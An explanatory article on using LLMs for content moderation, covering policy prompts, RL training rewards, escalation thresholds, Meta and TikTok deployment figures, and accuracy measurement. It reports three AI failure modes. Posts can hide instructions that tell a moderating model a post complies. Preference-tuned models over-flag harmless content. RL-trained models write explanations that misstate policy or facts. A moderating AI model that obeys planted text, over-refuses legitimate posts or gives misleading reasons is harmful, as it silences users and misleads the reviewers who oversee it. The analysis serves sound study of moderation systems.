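TikTok's system scans the pictures, sound, keywords and links in each video before the video reaches the recommendation feed, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026). The system can detect smoking from a cigarette and the position of a person's hand. It may have trouble telling kombucha from alcohol, or a religious symbol from an extremist logo. TikTok removes a video automatically only when the system's confidence is high, and sends ambiguous videos to people.

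This order saves a lot of money, but it limits what the LLM can catch. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the classifiers pass 800 of them to an LLM that recognizes 95%, the system catches 760, or 76%. Even a perfect LLM could not catch more than 800. The missing 200 probably include many posts in coded language, which classifiers handle poorly and which is one of the main reasons for using an LLM. Unless a user reports those posts or something else draws attention to them, the LLM never receives them. It might miss some even if it did. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* warns that advanced models still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language.

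A company can also use an expensive model to train a cheap one. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment in which three LLMs voted on whether texts showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on labels from experts. A platform that did the same for hate speech would pay for the LLM only during training and would get much better coverage from its first stage. But the classifier would learn the LLM's mistakes, so both stages could miss the same posts.

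### Putting the policy in the prompt

A general-purpose LLM has not been trained on how a particular platform applies its rules. The simplest remedy is to include the rules in the prompt, which researchers call policy-as-prompt. The platform can then change the model's instructions by editing a sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) mentions gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model returns a decision on each post with an explanation.

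The wording of a policy can change a model's decisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a prompt led to inconsistent decisions. Models also differ in how readily they flag content as abusive, whatever the prompt. Kath and colleagues review work in which models tuned to follow instructions flagged too little, while chat models tuned on human preferences flagged too much, probably because their makers had trained them to be cautious. These models, such as Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, are old, and current ones may behave differently, but a platform still has to measure whether the model it uses flags too much or too little. An overcautious model might remove the teacher's post even when given the exception for condemnation.

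### Training on labels and on rewards

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Engineers train it on posts that people have labeled until it reproduces their labels. This can teach a model how a platform applies a vague phrase, but good labels take a long time to produce. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of correction. Expanding the set from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

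Reinforcement learning gets more out of each label. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the model writes several answers about the same post, and a formula gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. How strongly it does so depends on the difference between an answer's reward and the group's average, in standard deviations (the full formula has a small constant to prevent division by zero):

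advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers about the teacher's post and only one correctly finds no violation. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. If all four answers had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the post.

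Rewarding only the right label went wrong. The model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was writing little more than "true" or "false". Mathematicians can check a step in a proof and programmers can run their code, but nobody has an automatic way to check each step of an argument about hate speech. Liu and colleagues therefore built a reward from four equal parts:

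reward = ¼ × (correct label + correct format + suitable length + quality of reasoning)

For the last part, another LLM or a human annotator checks the reasoning against a list of questions. For the teacher's post, one question might be whether the model considered who wrote the slur and who was quoting it. The equal weights are a little surprising because, if each part runs from 0 to 1, a well-presented answer with the wrong label could score 0.75, while a correct label alone, in the right format, would score 0.5. A careful judge would usually mark down the reasoning behind a wrong label, so the reward depends heavily on how good the judge is.

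The experiments covered three tasks from Meta's real moderation data, named only Task1, Task2 and Task3. One sample question for the judge is whether the model compared two profile pictures correctly, which suggests that at least one task involved impersonation. The models were small open-weight Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

On Task1, the full reward raised one model's precision from 43% to 54% and its recall from 58% to 71%, compared with rewarding only the label and the format. The gain is useful, but nearly half of the model's flags were still wrong, and the ranges of uncertainty before and after overlap. Other settings had a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues increased the amount of data behind each model update from 128 examples to 2,048, recall on Task1 rose from 18% to 85%, measured at a threshold where 90% of flags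 are correct. An engineering choice unrelated to the policy can therefore determine whether a classifier is good or poor at the same task.

The evidence that reinforcement learning needs fewer labels is stronger than the evidence for any single score. With a few hundred examples, it often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. In one test, Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and picked out the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 worked as well as training on all 677. The formula above helps to explain this, since the model learns most from a post when some of its answers are better than others. The formula also suggests that experts' time is better spent labeling borderline cases, like the teacher's post, than labeling more examples of obvious threats.

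On Task2, reinforcement learning raised the share of single answers that were correct from 72% to 82%, largely by making the model choose more consistently among answers it could already produce.

The reasoning also made the model's probabilities too extreme. The model has usually written down its conclusion before it gives its label, so the probability comes out close to 0 or 1 even in a doubtful case. One remedy is to run the model several times and average the probabilities. If four runs on the teacher's post gave 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.98, the average would be 0.26, which is a much better sign that the case is doubtful. Liu and colleagues found that averaging helped a little, and that more than about four runs added almost nothing. On Task3, it helped far more to have the model make a first decision, answer some factual questions about the post, and then decide again. Recall at 90% precision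 rose from 5% to 59%. Any system that sends uncertain cases to people needs such a correction, because otherwise hardly any case looks uncertain.

The model's written reasons also call for some caution. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct labels, it produced tidy explanations that supported the expected label but sometimes misstated the policy or the facts. They added a reward for sound reasoning to reduce this problem. A moderator who reads that the caption condemns the slur should still look at the caption, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model chose its label.

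Liu and colleagues write that their method can produce classifiers that surpass average human performance and approach the accuracy of experts. But the paper compares training methods with one another and gives no scores for human reviewers or experts on the three tasks, so it is very weak evidence that the classifiers outperform people. It does provide good evidence about how to train such a model cheaply.

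### A small model that follows any policy

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both tie a model to one reading of the rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues at the company Zentropi built a smaller model, CoPE, to try to avoid this. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early 15,000-word rulebook, helped build it. CoPE has nine billion parameters and can run on a single consumer-grade graphics card. It takes a policy and a text, and returns only a 0 or a 1.

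A model trained on thousands of hate speech labels may learn what hate speech usually looks like and make little use of the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another. One policy might ban every use of a slur, while another lets people quote it to criticize it. A text that quotes the slur critically then appears twice in the training data with opposite labels, and the model can get both right only by using the policy's text. Each subject had five main policy versions, from very permissive to very strict, and for some subjects smaller changes to the definitions brought the total to roughly 15 to 25.

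The method works only if each policy gives one clear answer for each text. To find unclear passages, the team had an LLM paraphrase a policy. An automated labeling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same texts. People examined only the texts that received different labels, and revised the policy until agreement was high. This saved a great deal of labeling, but if the tool misread both versions in the same way, the labels matched and nobody checked them.

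The table gives results for CoPE and GPT-4o as precision / recall / F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal test | 89% / 93% / 91% | 97% / 78% / 87% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test | 80% / 88% / 84% | 91% / 78% / 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% / 87% / 90% | 64% / 89% / 75% |
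| Sexual content | 96% / 83% / 89% | 95% / 72% / 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% / 88% | 84% / 93% / 88% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% / 73% | 100% / 17% / 30% |

The comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, does not show that CoPE matches today's best models, which are much stronger. CoPE also had an advantage on the internal tests because their policies and labels came from a process similar to the one that produced its training data. But the two models tied on the public Ethos test, and GPT-4o is about a hundred times larger, so CoPE makes it much more practical to apply a written policy to every post. CoPE responds in under 200 milliseconds, which may still exceed the team's own limit for real-time filtering.

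Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only on English text, and the model gives no reasons for its decisions. To keep their policies clear, they also left out any rule that required a judgment about an author's intentions. That restriction matters more for the teacher's post, because an exception for people who quote a slur in order to condemn it is a rule about intentions. A platform could rewrite the exception as a rule about words, for instance by requiring the caption to explicitly criticize the slur. But "Our students deserve better" never mentions the slur, so the teacher's post might break the policy under the clearer rule.

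### Is a written policy enough?

Neumann and colleagues argued in 2026 that a written policy in a prompt is not enough to govern moderation. Their main reasons were that a prompt cannot guarantee what a model will do, and that moderation involves more than applying a text, since people also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as their community changes. Neumann and colleagues concluded that LLMs should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

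The point about guarantees is correct but proves little by itself, since human moderators cannot guarantee a result either. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that Facebook's moderators got more than one decision in ten wrong. Neumann and colleagues made a conceptual argument and ran no experiment, so they could not show that prompted models do worse.

LLMs have some weaknesses that people lack. A user can hide an instruction in a post, such as a line of tiny text telling the model that the post complies with the policy. A moderator would dismiss it or take it as a sign of guilt, but a model may follow it. Neumann and colleagues also point out that a model gives its developer's instructions priority over those of the business using it. A platform that rents a model therefore adds its policy to a set of instructions that it does not fully control. This is less of a concern for a company with its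 own model. Training like CoPE's reduces the concern further, because it makes a model much more likely, though not certain, to apply the policy it receives.

How much deliberation a platform would lose by using an LLM depends on who moderates it now. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, large platforms mostly don't allow front-line reviewers to use discretion, and they write their rules to require as little judgment as possible. Replacing these reviewers with an LLM therefore removes less deliberation than Neumann and colleagues suggest. Their argument is much stronger for volunteer-run communities, where the same people write the rules, apply them and hear the complaints.

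Large platforms could still lose useful objections to their rules. A reviewer who has to remove ten posts like the teacher's may tell a supervisor that the rule is wrong, while a model that only returns labels will keep applying it. Neumann and colleagues also worry that people will rewrite rules to suit what a model can apply, and CoPE's exclusion of intentions shows how this could happen even when the people writing the rules mean well. These are good reasons for people to write and test the policy and regularly check its effects. They do not show that a person must take part in every decision, such as removing another copy of a scam that has already been removed many times.

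### Old decisions and new rules

A model trained on human decisions also learns the mistakes in them. Meta trained its models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on a Financial Times report. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that the training material included decisions on appeals.

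Occasional slips by tired reviewers do less damage than mistakes the reviewers share, because over many examples the slips partly cancel out. Suppose a platform showed its reviewers pictures without captions for years, so they removed most photographs of racist graffiti, including those posted in protest. A model trained on their decisions would learn to remove the teacher's post. If engineers then tested the model on other decisions by the same reviewers, it would seem very accurate.

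Decisions on appeals are probably better labels, since somebody has looked at the case again. But they cover only the decisions that users contested, so the model gets no correction from a mistake that nobody appeals. People rarely appeal when a platform wrongly leaves their posts up, so a model trained on appeals would learn more about excessive removals than about missed violations.

Expert labels avoid some of these problems, which is why Liu and colleagues wanted to get by with a few hundred of them. But experts can disagree too. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people with different psychological traits consistently differed on whether the same messages were harmful. For such posts, a platform has to choose a label and write that choice into its policy, because it cannot simply discover the correct one.

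Policies also change. Suppose the platform decides that people who condemn a slur must blur it in their pictures. The teacher's original post now breaks the rules, and each part of the system needs different work:

- With policy-as-prompt, staff can edit a sentence and then test the new wording. Neumann and colleagues note that the writing and testing determine how fast a platform can really adapt.
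- For CoPE, staff also edit the policy and need no new training, as long as the new rule has a clear answer for each text.
- A fine-tuned model has learned from labels that are now wrong. Experts have to relabel the affected examples, and engineers have to train the model again.
- With reinforcement learning, a few hundred new labels may be enough, but the platform needs experts who have learned the new rule.
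- The older classifiers need new labels too. Otherwise they may give the newly banned posts low scores, and the LLM with the updated policy will never receive them.

If the platform relaxes a rule, it must also review its stored signatures. Otherwise, matching will keep removing copies of pictures that the new policy allows.

### How far deployment has gone

Meta was already using LLMs for some of this work in the spring of 2025. It wrote in a quarterly report that they were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to the US radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI much more widely over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. AI would take on more of the work that suits it, such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, like drug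 sales and scams, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals when Meta disables an account, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system had consistently beaten the existing ones in all of its tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

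Three months later, the Financial Times reported that Meta had sped up its shift from human review to AI. A Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figures to four people familiar with the plans. It says Meta had used LLMs this year to replace about 50% of requests for human review and wanted to cut human involvement further by the end of the year. For some types of content, human review might fall by more than 90%. A Ukrainian summary, Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, gives the same account and also qualifies the 90% figure with "possibly".

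Other outlets changed the claim. The Decoder puts the 50% in 2025. Social Media Today attributes it to Meta rather than to the four sources, and applies the 90% to moderation in general. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* changes the 90% to more than 90% of content review employees, though only for certain types of content. The two close summaries don't support any of these changes.

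The differences matter because most moderation never involved a request for human review. Suppose a system flags 10,000 posts, and the older software handles 9,000 and sends 1,000 to people. If LLMs take over half of those requests, the automated share rises from 90% to 95%. If they take over 90%, it reaches 99%. Software therefore makes nearly all the decisions even when LLMs replace only half of human review. A 90% cut in requests also doesn't mean a 90% cut in staff, because the remaining cases probably take the longest.

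Meta was also changing the model behind the system. It had used Google's Gemini for moderation, but told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to heise online. The switch gives Meta control over the model's training and over the instructions that rank above its policy. Earlier test results may no longer apply, because two models can judge the same post differently under the same policy. Meta rejected employees' complaints that the rollout was too fast and that the company had too few ways to measure performance. Complaints continued in November, when employees told the Guardian that the AI systems had difficulty with nuance, especially in languages other than English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

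TikTok publishes a different measure, the share of removed videos that automated systems took down. The figures below come from Malinga's *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (2026), The Korea Times and allAfrica's *Kenya*.

| Quarter | Videos removed worldwide | Removed by automation | Automated share | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.5 million | 87.0% | 22.8 million |
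| January to March 2026 | 184 million | 178 million | 96.7% | 6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% | 5 million |

The number of removals that did not come from automation fell by more than three quarters in half a year, as automation's share rose from 87% to 97%. TikTok describes its automated enforcement as "trend models and AI moderation" but does not say how much of the work LLMs do. Automation's share also varies by country. In South Korea, it was about 87% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with almost 97% worldwide.

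TikTok's automated share is easy to confuse with its share of removals made before any user report, which was 99.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and is a measure like Facebook's 97% for hate speech. That second figure includes videos that software flagged and a person then removed, so it can be high while people still make many of the decisions. The automated share counts only removals, so it excludes cases where a moderator watches a flagged video and leaves it up.

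## How cases are chosen for human review

As AI takes over more moderation decisions, the choice of which cases still go to people matters more. The LLM judged the teacher's photograph four times, and its estimated probability of a violation averaged 0.26. It would leave the post up, with about a one in four chance of being wrong. Whether a moderator should check that decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much the review would cost, and how often the moderator would also be wrong.

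### What sends a case to a person

Most systems start with the model's confidence when choosing cases for human review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice of setting two thresholds on a post's harmfulness score and sending posts that score between them to people. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the teacher's post would go to a moderator.

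On a large platform there are usually more doubtful posts than reviewers can handle, so the system also has to rank them. Meta (2024) still names the factors it used in 2020: severity, speed of spread and likelihood of violation. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give the formula that Meta used at the time to value the removal of a violating post:

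integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps a serious violation from ranking too low because its audience is small. Suppose an insult has a severity of 1 and will get 10,000 views, while a death threat has a severity of 50 and will get 20. Without the constant, the insult scores 10,000 and the threat 1,000. With a constant of 500, they score 10,500 and 26,000, so the threat ranks higher. A post the system doesn't select stays up without review, though it can move up the list if it starts to spread.

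In August 2021, Meta tested this system against its previous ranking. The new system raised the total integrity value of reviewed content by 13% with the same number of reviewers, although the uncertainty range was 1% to 25%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old ranking would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match that result.

A user report can also bring a post to a reviewer, but it doesn't guarantee a review. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on reports, many of them about harmless posts. Meta says its technology can now act on a report or dismiss it without a person. King and Gotimer noted that it can also handle identical reports together, so a thousand complaints about one post don't require a thousand reviews. Many complaints may be a sign of real harm, or of an organized campaign against an innocent user.

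Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024) describes a second review for certain users, often prominent ones, before the company acts against them. In October 2021, about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were listed for this review. They included politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Meta was also extending a second kind of cross-check to all users, which ranked cases by topic, severity of the penalty, chance of a mistake, predicted reach and sensitivity of the account. Cross-check handled several thousand cases a day, compared with millions of enforcement actions. It guards against wrongful removals but doesn't catch harmful posts that the system never flagged.

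Meta also reserves some decisions, including reports to law enforcement, for people, no matter how confident the model is. Finally, a platform can send reviewers a random sample of cases, which may include posts that no model, user or list has flagged.

### The escalation rule

A simple calculation can combine most of these considerations. Let p be the model's chance of error on a case, h the reviewer's chance of error, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. If the model decides alone, the expected cost is p × E. If a person decides, it is R + h × E. The platform should therefore escalate a case when

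(p − h) × E > R, or equivalently p > h + R ÷ E

Suppose reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, an error costs $10 and a review costs $0.50. The threshold for sending a case to a person is then 3% + $0.50/$10 = 8%. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a case, its decision costs $2.00 on average and a reviewer's costs $0.80, so a person should decide. At 5%, the model's decision costs $0.50 on average and a reviewer's still costs $0.80, so the model should decide. The teacher's post, at 26%, is well above the threshold.

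Severity and reach affect the threshold through E, the cost of a mistake. If a mistake about a credible threat costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 3.05%, and people should review almost any case they would judge more reliably than the model would. If a mistake about a post with a handful of views costs $1, the threshold is 53%.

Suppose the system handles 100,000 cases a day at the original prices. The model's chance of error is 30% on 1,000 of them, 15% on 2,000, 10% on 3,000 and 2% on the remaining 94,000. The table shows what happens if the company halves its review capacity, or if it keeps its staff but counts only $2 of the $10 that each error costs.

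| | Threshold | Reviews a day | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 8% | 6,000 | 2,060 |
| Half the review capacity | between 10% and 15% | 3,000 | 2,270 |
| Errors priced at $2 | 28% | 1,000 | 2,510 |

Halving review capacity saves $1,500 a day but causes 210 more errors, which cost $2,100. A review still costs $0.50, but reviewers' time is now scarce, so the platform has to act as if each review cost at least $0.70.

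*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) builds this scarcity into the rule. Its model accounts for the delay that escalating a case adds for later cases, so the threshold depends on the length of the queue. The paper assumes that experts never err and tests the method on mathematical and medical questions, so its results support the form of the rule but not any particular threshold for moderation. Lykouris and Weng similarly argue against using a fixed threshold in moderation. Such a threshold lets the queue grow on busy days while harmful posts wait, and on quiet days it keeps back doubtful posts that reviewers have time to check.

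Meta's capacity for human review has been falling. An employee told the Guardian in November 2026 that moderation was running with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). LLMs had also taken over about half of the requests for human review, which left less work for the remaining staff. The threshold for sending a case to a person rises only if capacity falls faster than the number of cases that deserve review.

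An error price that is set too low is harder to notice. In the example, the company saves $2,500 a day on reviews and makes 450 extra errors, which it prices at $2 each, or $900. It records a gain of $1,600 a day, but at the true price of $10 each, the errors cost $4,500. The $3,600 difference falls on people such as the owner of a wrongly disabled account or the target of a threat that stayed up.

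When product teams decide for themselves whether to request a manual risk review, even a careful team may set its threshold for requesting one too high, because a review delays the team's work while most of the harm from a missed risk falls on users.

### Predicting when the model is wrong

The rule requires an estimate of p, and a model's own confidence is often a poor estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (January 2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company Zefr, proposed training a second model to predict when an LLM's moderation decision is wrong.

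The LLM answers with a single digit: 0 if the content does not fall into the category in question, 1 if it does, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the definition is. The second model then reads three kinds of signal:

- **Probabilities of the possible answers.** If the LLM gives 0.70 to "no" and 0.25 to "yes", its highest probability is 0.70 and the margin between the top two is 0.45. Another measure is entropy, −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the probability of each answer. It is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads out.
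- **Stated confidence.** The LLM gives a number from 0 to 100 and a band from "very low" to "very high".
- **Reasons for doubt.** An answer of 2 or 3 shows whether the LLM lacked evidence or found the policy unclear. The platform can send a case with poor evidence to a senior reviewer and an unclear rule to the people who write the policy.

Bachar and colleagues also tried signals from the LLM's written reasoning, but left them out of the results. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem at Meta.

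The second model is a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum of the signals. Training sets the weights so that the sum is close to 1 when the LLM was right and 0 when it was wrong, with a penalty for large weights because many of the signals overlap. A further step turns the sum into a probability that the LLM is right, and the system accepts the LLM's answer if that probability is above a threshold. The team chose the threshold on separate data to minimize cost.

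One dataset had 1,680 English texts labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, in three categories: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. The test sets had about 900 decisions on texts, including 150 errors, and about 300 on videos, including 45 errors. Bachar and colleagues compared the second model with three single measures: the highest probability, the margin and the entropy. The table gives some of the costs and review counts they reported.

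| LLM and data | Trust every answer | Best single measure | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, texts | $127 | $132, 331 reviews | $38, 148 reviews |
| GPT-4.1-mini, texts | $127 | $69, 258 reviews | $45, 212 reviews |
| GPT-4o-mini, videos | $42 | $37, 107 reviews | $22, 80 reviews |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | $42 | $51, 90 reviews | $40, 20 reviews |
| Qwen3-32B, videos | $42 | $47, 35 reviews | $47, 46 reviews |

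The second model ranked errors better than any single measure for all seven LLMs tested on texts, but for only three of the nine tested on videos. The probabilities were the most useful signals for most LLMs. Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%.

The dollar savings are too large, because the cost formula credits each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors, then subtracts the same amount again as a benefit of the review. For GPT-4o-mini on texts, the published scores imply that the second model caught 105 of the 150 errors with 148 reviews, and that the best single measure caught 117 with 331. The study prices a review at about 0.64 of an error. In plain accounting, with an error as the unit of cost:

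- trusting every answer costs 150
- the best single measure costs 33 + 0.64 × 331 ≈ 245
- the second model costs 45 + 0.64 × 148 ≈ 140

The second model is therefore much cheaper than the single measure, but only about 7% cheaper than having no reviewers. If a review costs 0.64 of an error, a case is worth escalating only when the LLM has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, even if reviewers are perfect. About 71% of the cases that the second model escalated were errors, only slightly above that threshold, so the saving is small.

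The study based the cost of an error on the customers a company would lose because of it, which leaves out harm to anyone else. If an error cost 20 times as much as a review, as in the $10 example, the two methods would cost about the same at these thresholds, because the single measure caught 12 more errors but required 183 more reviews. The second model lets a company do fewer reviews and catch nearly as many errors, but it is less useful to a company mainly worried about the 45 errors that no reviewer saw.

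### Confident errors

In the example of 100,000 cases, 1,880 of the 2,060 daily errors are among the 94,000 cases that the model decides with a 2% chance of error. Reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, so the platform is right not to send them all of these cases, as long as the 2% estimate is accurate. Suppose 1,000 of those posts use new slang, and the model gets 40% of them wrong while still estimating a 2% chance of error. People should review all 1,000, but the platform won't send them any because the model's estimate is too low.

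Overconfidence of this kind is common. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six fairly small general-purpose LLMs from 2024 on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. Newer models may do better. Hu then measured the error rate on the items left to each model if people reviewed the half on which it was least confident. The rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, so about one in four of its most confident answers was still wrong. One statement that OLMo missed contained no slur but said that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

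Engineers can make a model's confidence less extreme by dividing its log-odds by a constant. In Hu's tests, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The adjustment helps a platform that uses a fixed threshold, such as 8%, because more cases will cross it. But it doesn't change the order of the cases, so if reviewers have time for 6,000, they get the same 6,000 as before, and the slang posts stay at the back of the queue.

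The mistake can also sustain itself. Lykouris and Weng, like Saketos and colleagues, point out that a platform learns the right answer only for cases that people review. If the model is confident about the slang posts, nobody reviews them, so the platform gets no evidence that the model is wrong. Saketos and colleagues address this by assuming the worst accuracy that the evidence allows, which sends more of the poorly understood cases to people until they have reviewed enough of them. Meta's 2022 ranking system also sent reviewers some posts in order to measure how reliable a particular classifier was.

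Random sampling doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Reviewing one in 200 of the 94,000 confident cases would take 470 reviews a day and cost $235. On an average day, the sample would include five slang posts, two of which the model had misjudged. Two errors are too few to show a pattern, but after a month there would be about 60. Finding rarer errors would take a larger sample or more time.

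A more targeted way to choose cases is to look for disagreement between a classifier's decisions on two versions of the same post. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) gave a classifier 3,017 posts, each in English and in a mixture of Tamil and English. The system sent a post to a person whenever the two versions led to different actions. On the mixed-language posts, this reduced the share of hateful posts wrongly allowed from 1.1% to 0.3%, and the share of innocent posts wrongly flagged from 10.4% to 4.6%. The share sent to reviewers rose from 29.7% to 35.5%. A rule based on the classifier's confidence sent 41.7% to reviewers and still allowed 1.6% of the hateful posts. The study did not include the cost of producing a second version of each post, which a real platform would have to pay.

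A platform can also compare two models' decisions and have people review the cases where they disagree, but the models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a standard set of tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. The problem is worse in moderation, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and two models that are both wrong must give it. Comparing models therefore helps most when they have different training data and come from different companies, and it doesn't help with slang that neither understands.

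The users, researchers and journalists who report content understand the slang in it or are its targets. But if the platform has the LLM that first judged the content also judge the report, the LLM will probably give the same confident answer. An outside report corrects the model only if it reaches a person. In one case, threats were reviewed only after a journalist used personal contacts at Meta.

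### Clearing posts from the queue

Platforms also use confidence to take cases away from reviewers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company uses LLMs to remove posts from review queues "in certain circumstances" when it is highly confident that they break no rules. Reviewers can then spend their time on posts that are more likely to be violations. The report does not give the level of confidence Meta requires or how many posts it takes out of the queues this way.

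Having an LLM clear some posts can be very worthwhile if reviewers use the time saved to check others. Suppose an LLM clears 6,000 posts and is wrong about 1% of them, so 60 violations stay up. Reviewers with a 3% error rate would have made 180 mistakes on the same posts. If they instead review 6,000 other posts, 10% of which break the rules, they will find about 580 violations. If the company cuts their hours instead, it saves money, but nobody finds those 580 violations.

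This approach depends on the 1% estimate being accurate, and a platform will get little feedback if it isn't. Few people appeal when a post wrongly stays up, and the target of a threat may not know that the post was ever in a queue. Clearing posts without review also gives the system fewer reviewers' decisions to learn from. A platform can limit both problems by sending reviewers a random sample of cleared posts.

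Choosing which posts an LLM may clear from the review queue needs more care when users have reported them. Since January 2025, Meta has relied more on user reports to find less severe violations, and its description of clearing does not exclude reported posts. A coded insult could get past the classifiers, be reported by its target, and then be cleared without a moderator reading it because the LLM classified it as harmless.

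## How accurate automated moderation is, and how accuracy is measured

Any rule for choosing which cases people review depends on an estimate of how often the model is wrong. To make that estimate, someone has to decide the right answers and check enough of the model's decisions against them.

### Where the right answer comes from

A decision about the teacher's photograph of the slur counts as correct if it matches the label given by someone the platform trusts to interpret the policy, usually a member of the policy staff or a reviewer they have trained. Platforms rely on these labels because nobody can look up whether the photograph breaks the rules. Engineers call a set of posts labeled this way a gold set.

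Experts disagree too, so a careful team has two people label each post separately and measures how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. If two reviewers each flagged 3% of posts at random, they would still agree on about 94% of them, because both would leave most posts alone. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

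If the same two reviewers agreed on 98% of posts, kappa would be about 0.66. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.813 between its labelers on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, with a third person settling disagreements. That is strong agreement, but it only means that the labelers read the policy in the same way. They did not work for Bluesky, whose own staff might have read it differently.

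Meta uses a similar procedure, in which two people may review a sampled post and a third breaks the tie if they disagree (*Precision*, 2025). If each person is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the final label is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if their mistakes all come from the same faulty instruction, they will agree on the wrong label, and the final label will still be wrong 5% of the time.

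People's training and background knowledge can also affect how they label content. In its March 2026 report, Meta said that the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram had appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed the change to better training and workflows for reviewers, which affected how they labeled the samples. The apparent increase of about half may therefore not reflect any change in what users saw. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite an experiment in which people were less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

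### How many decisions to check

Estimating an overall error rate takes fairly little work. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 910 correct, precision is 91%, give or take about two percentage points. Showing that a serious failure almost never happens takes far more work.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and reviewers check n random decisions. The chance that they find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n checks with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 rules out rates above 1%, and one of 3,000 rules out rates above 0.1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, reviewers have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no failures. If they find one failure, they need to check about 47,000 decisions in total.

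Even with a failure rate of one in 10,000, a system that makes ten million decisions a day would fail 1,000 times a day. If the failures are credible threats that it clears as harmless, a platform has good reason to look for them.

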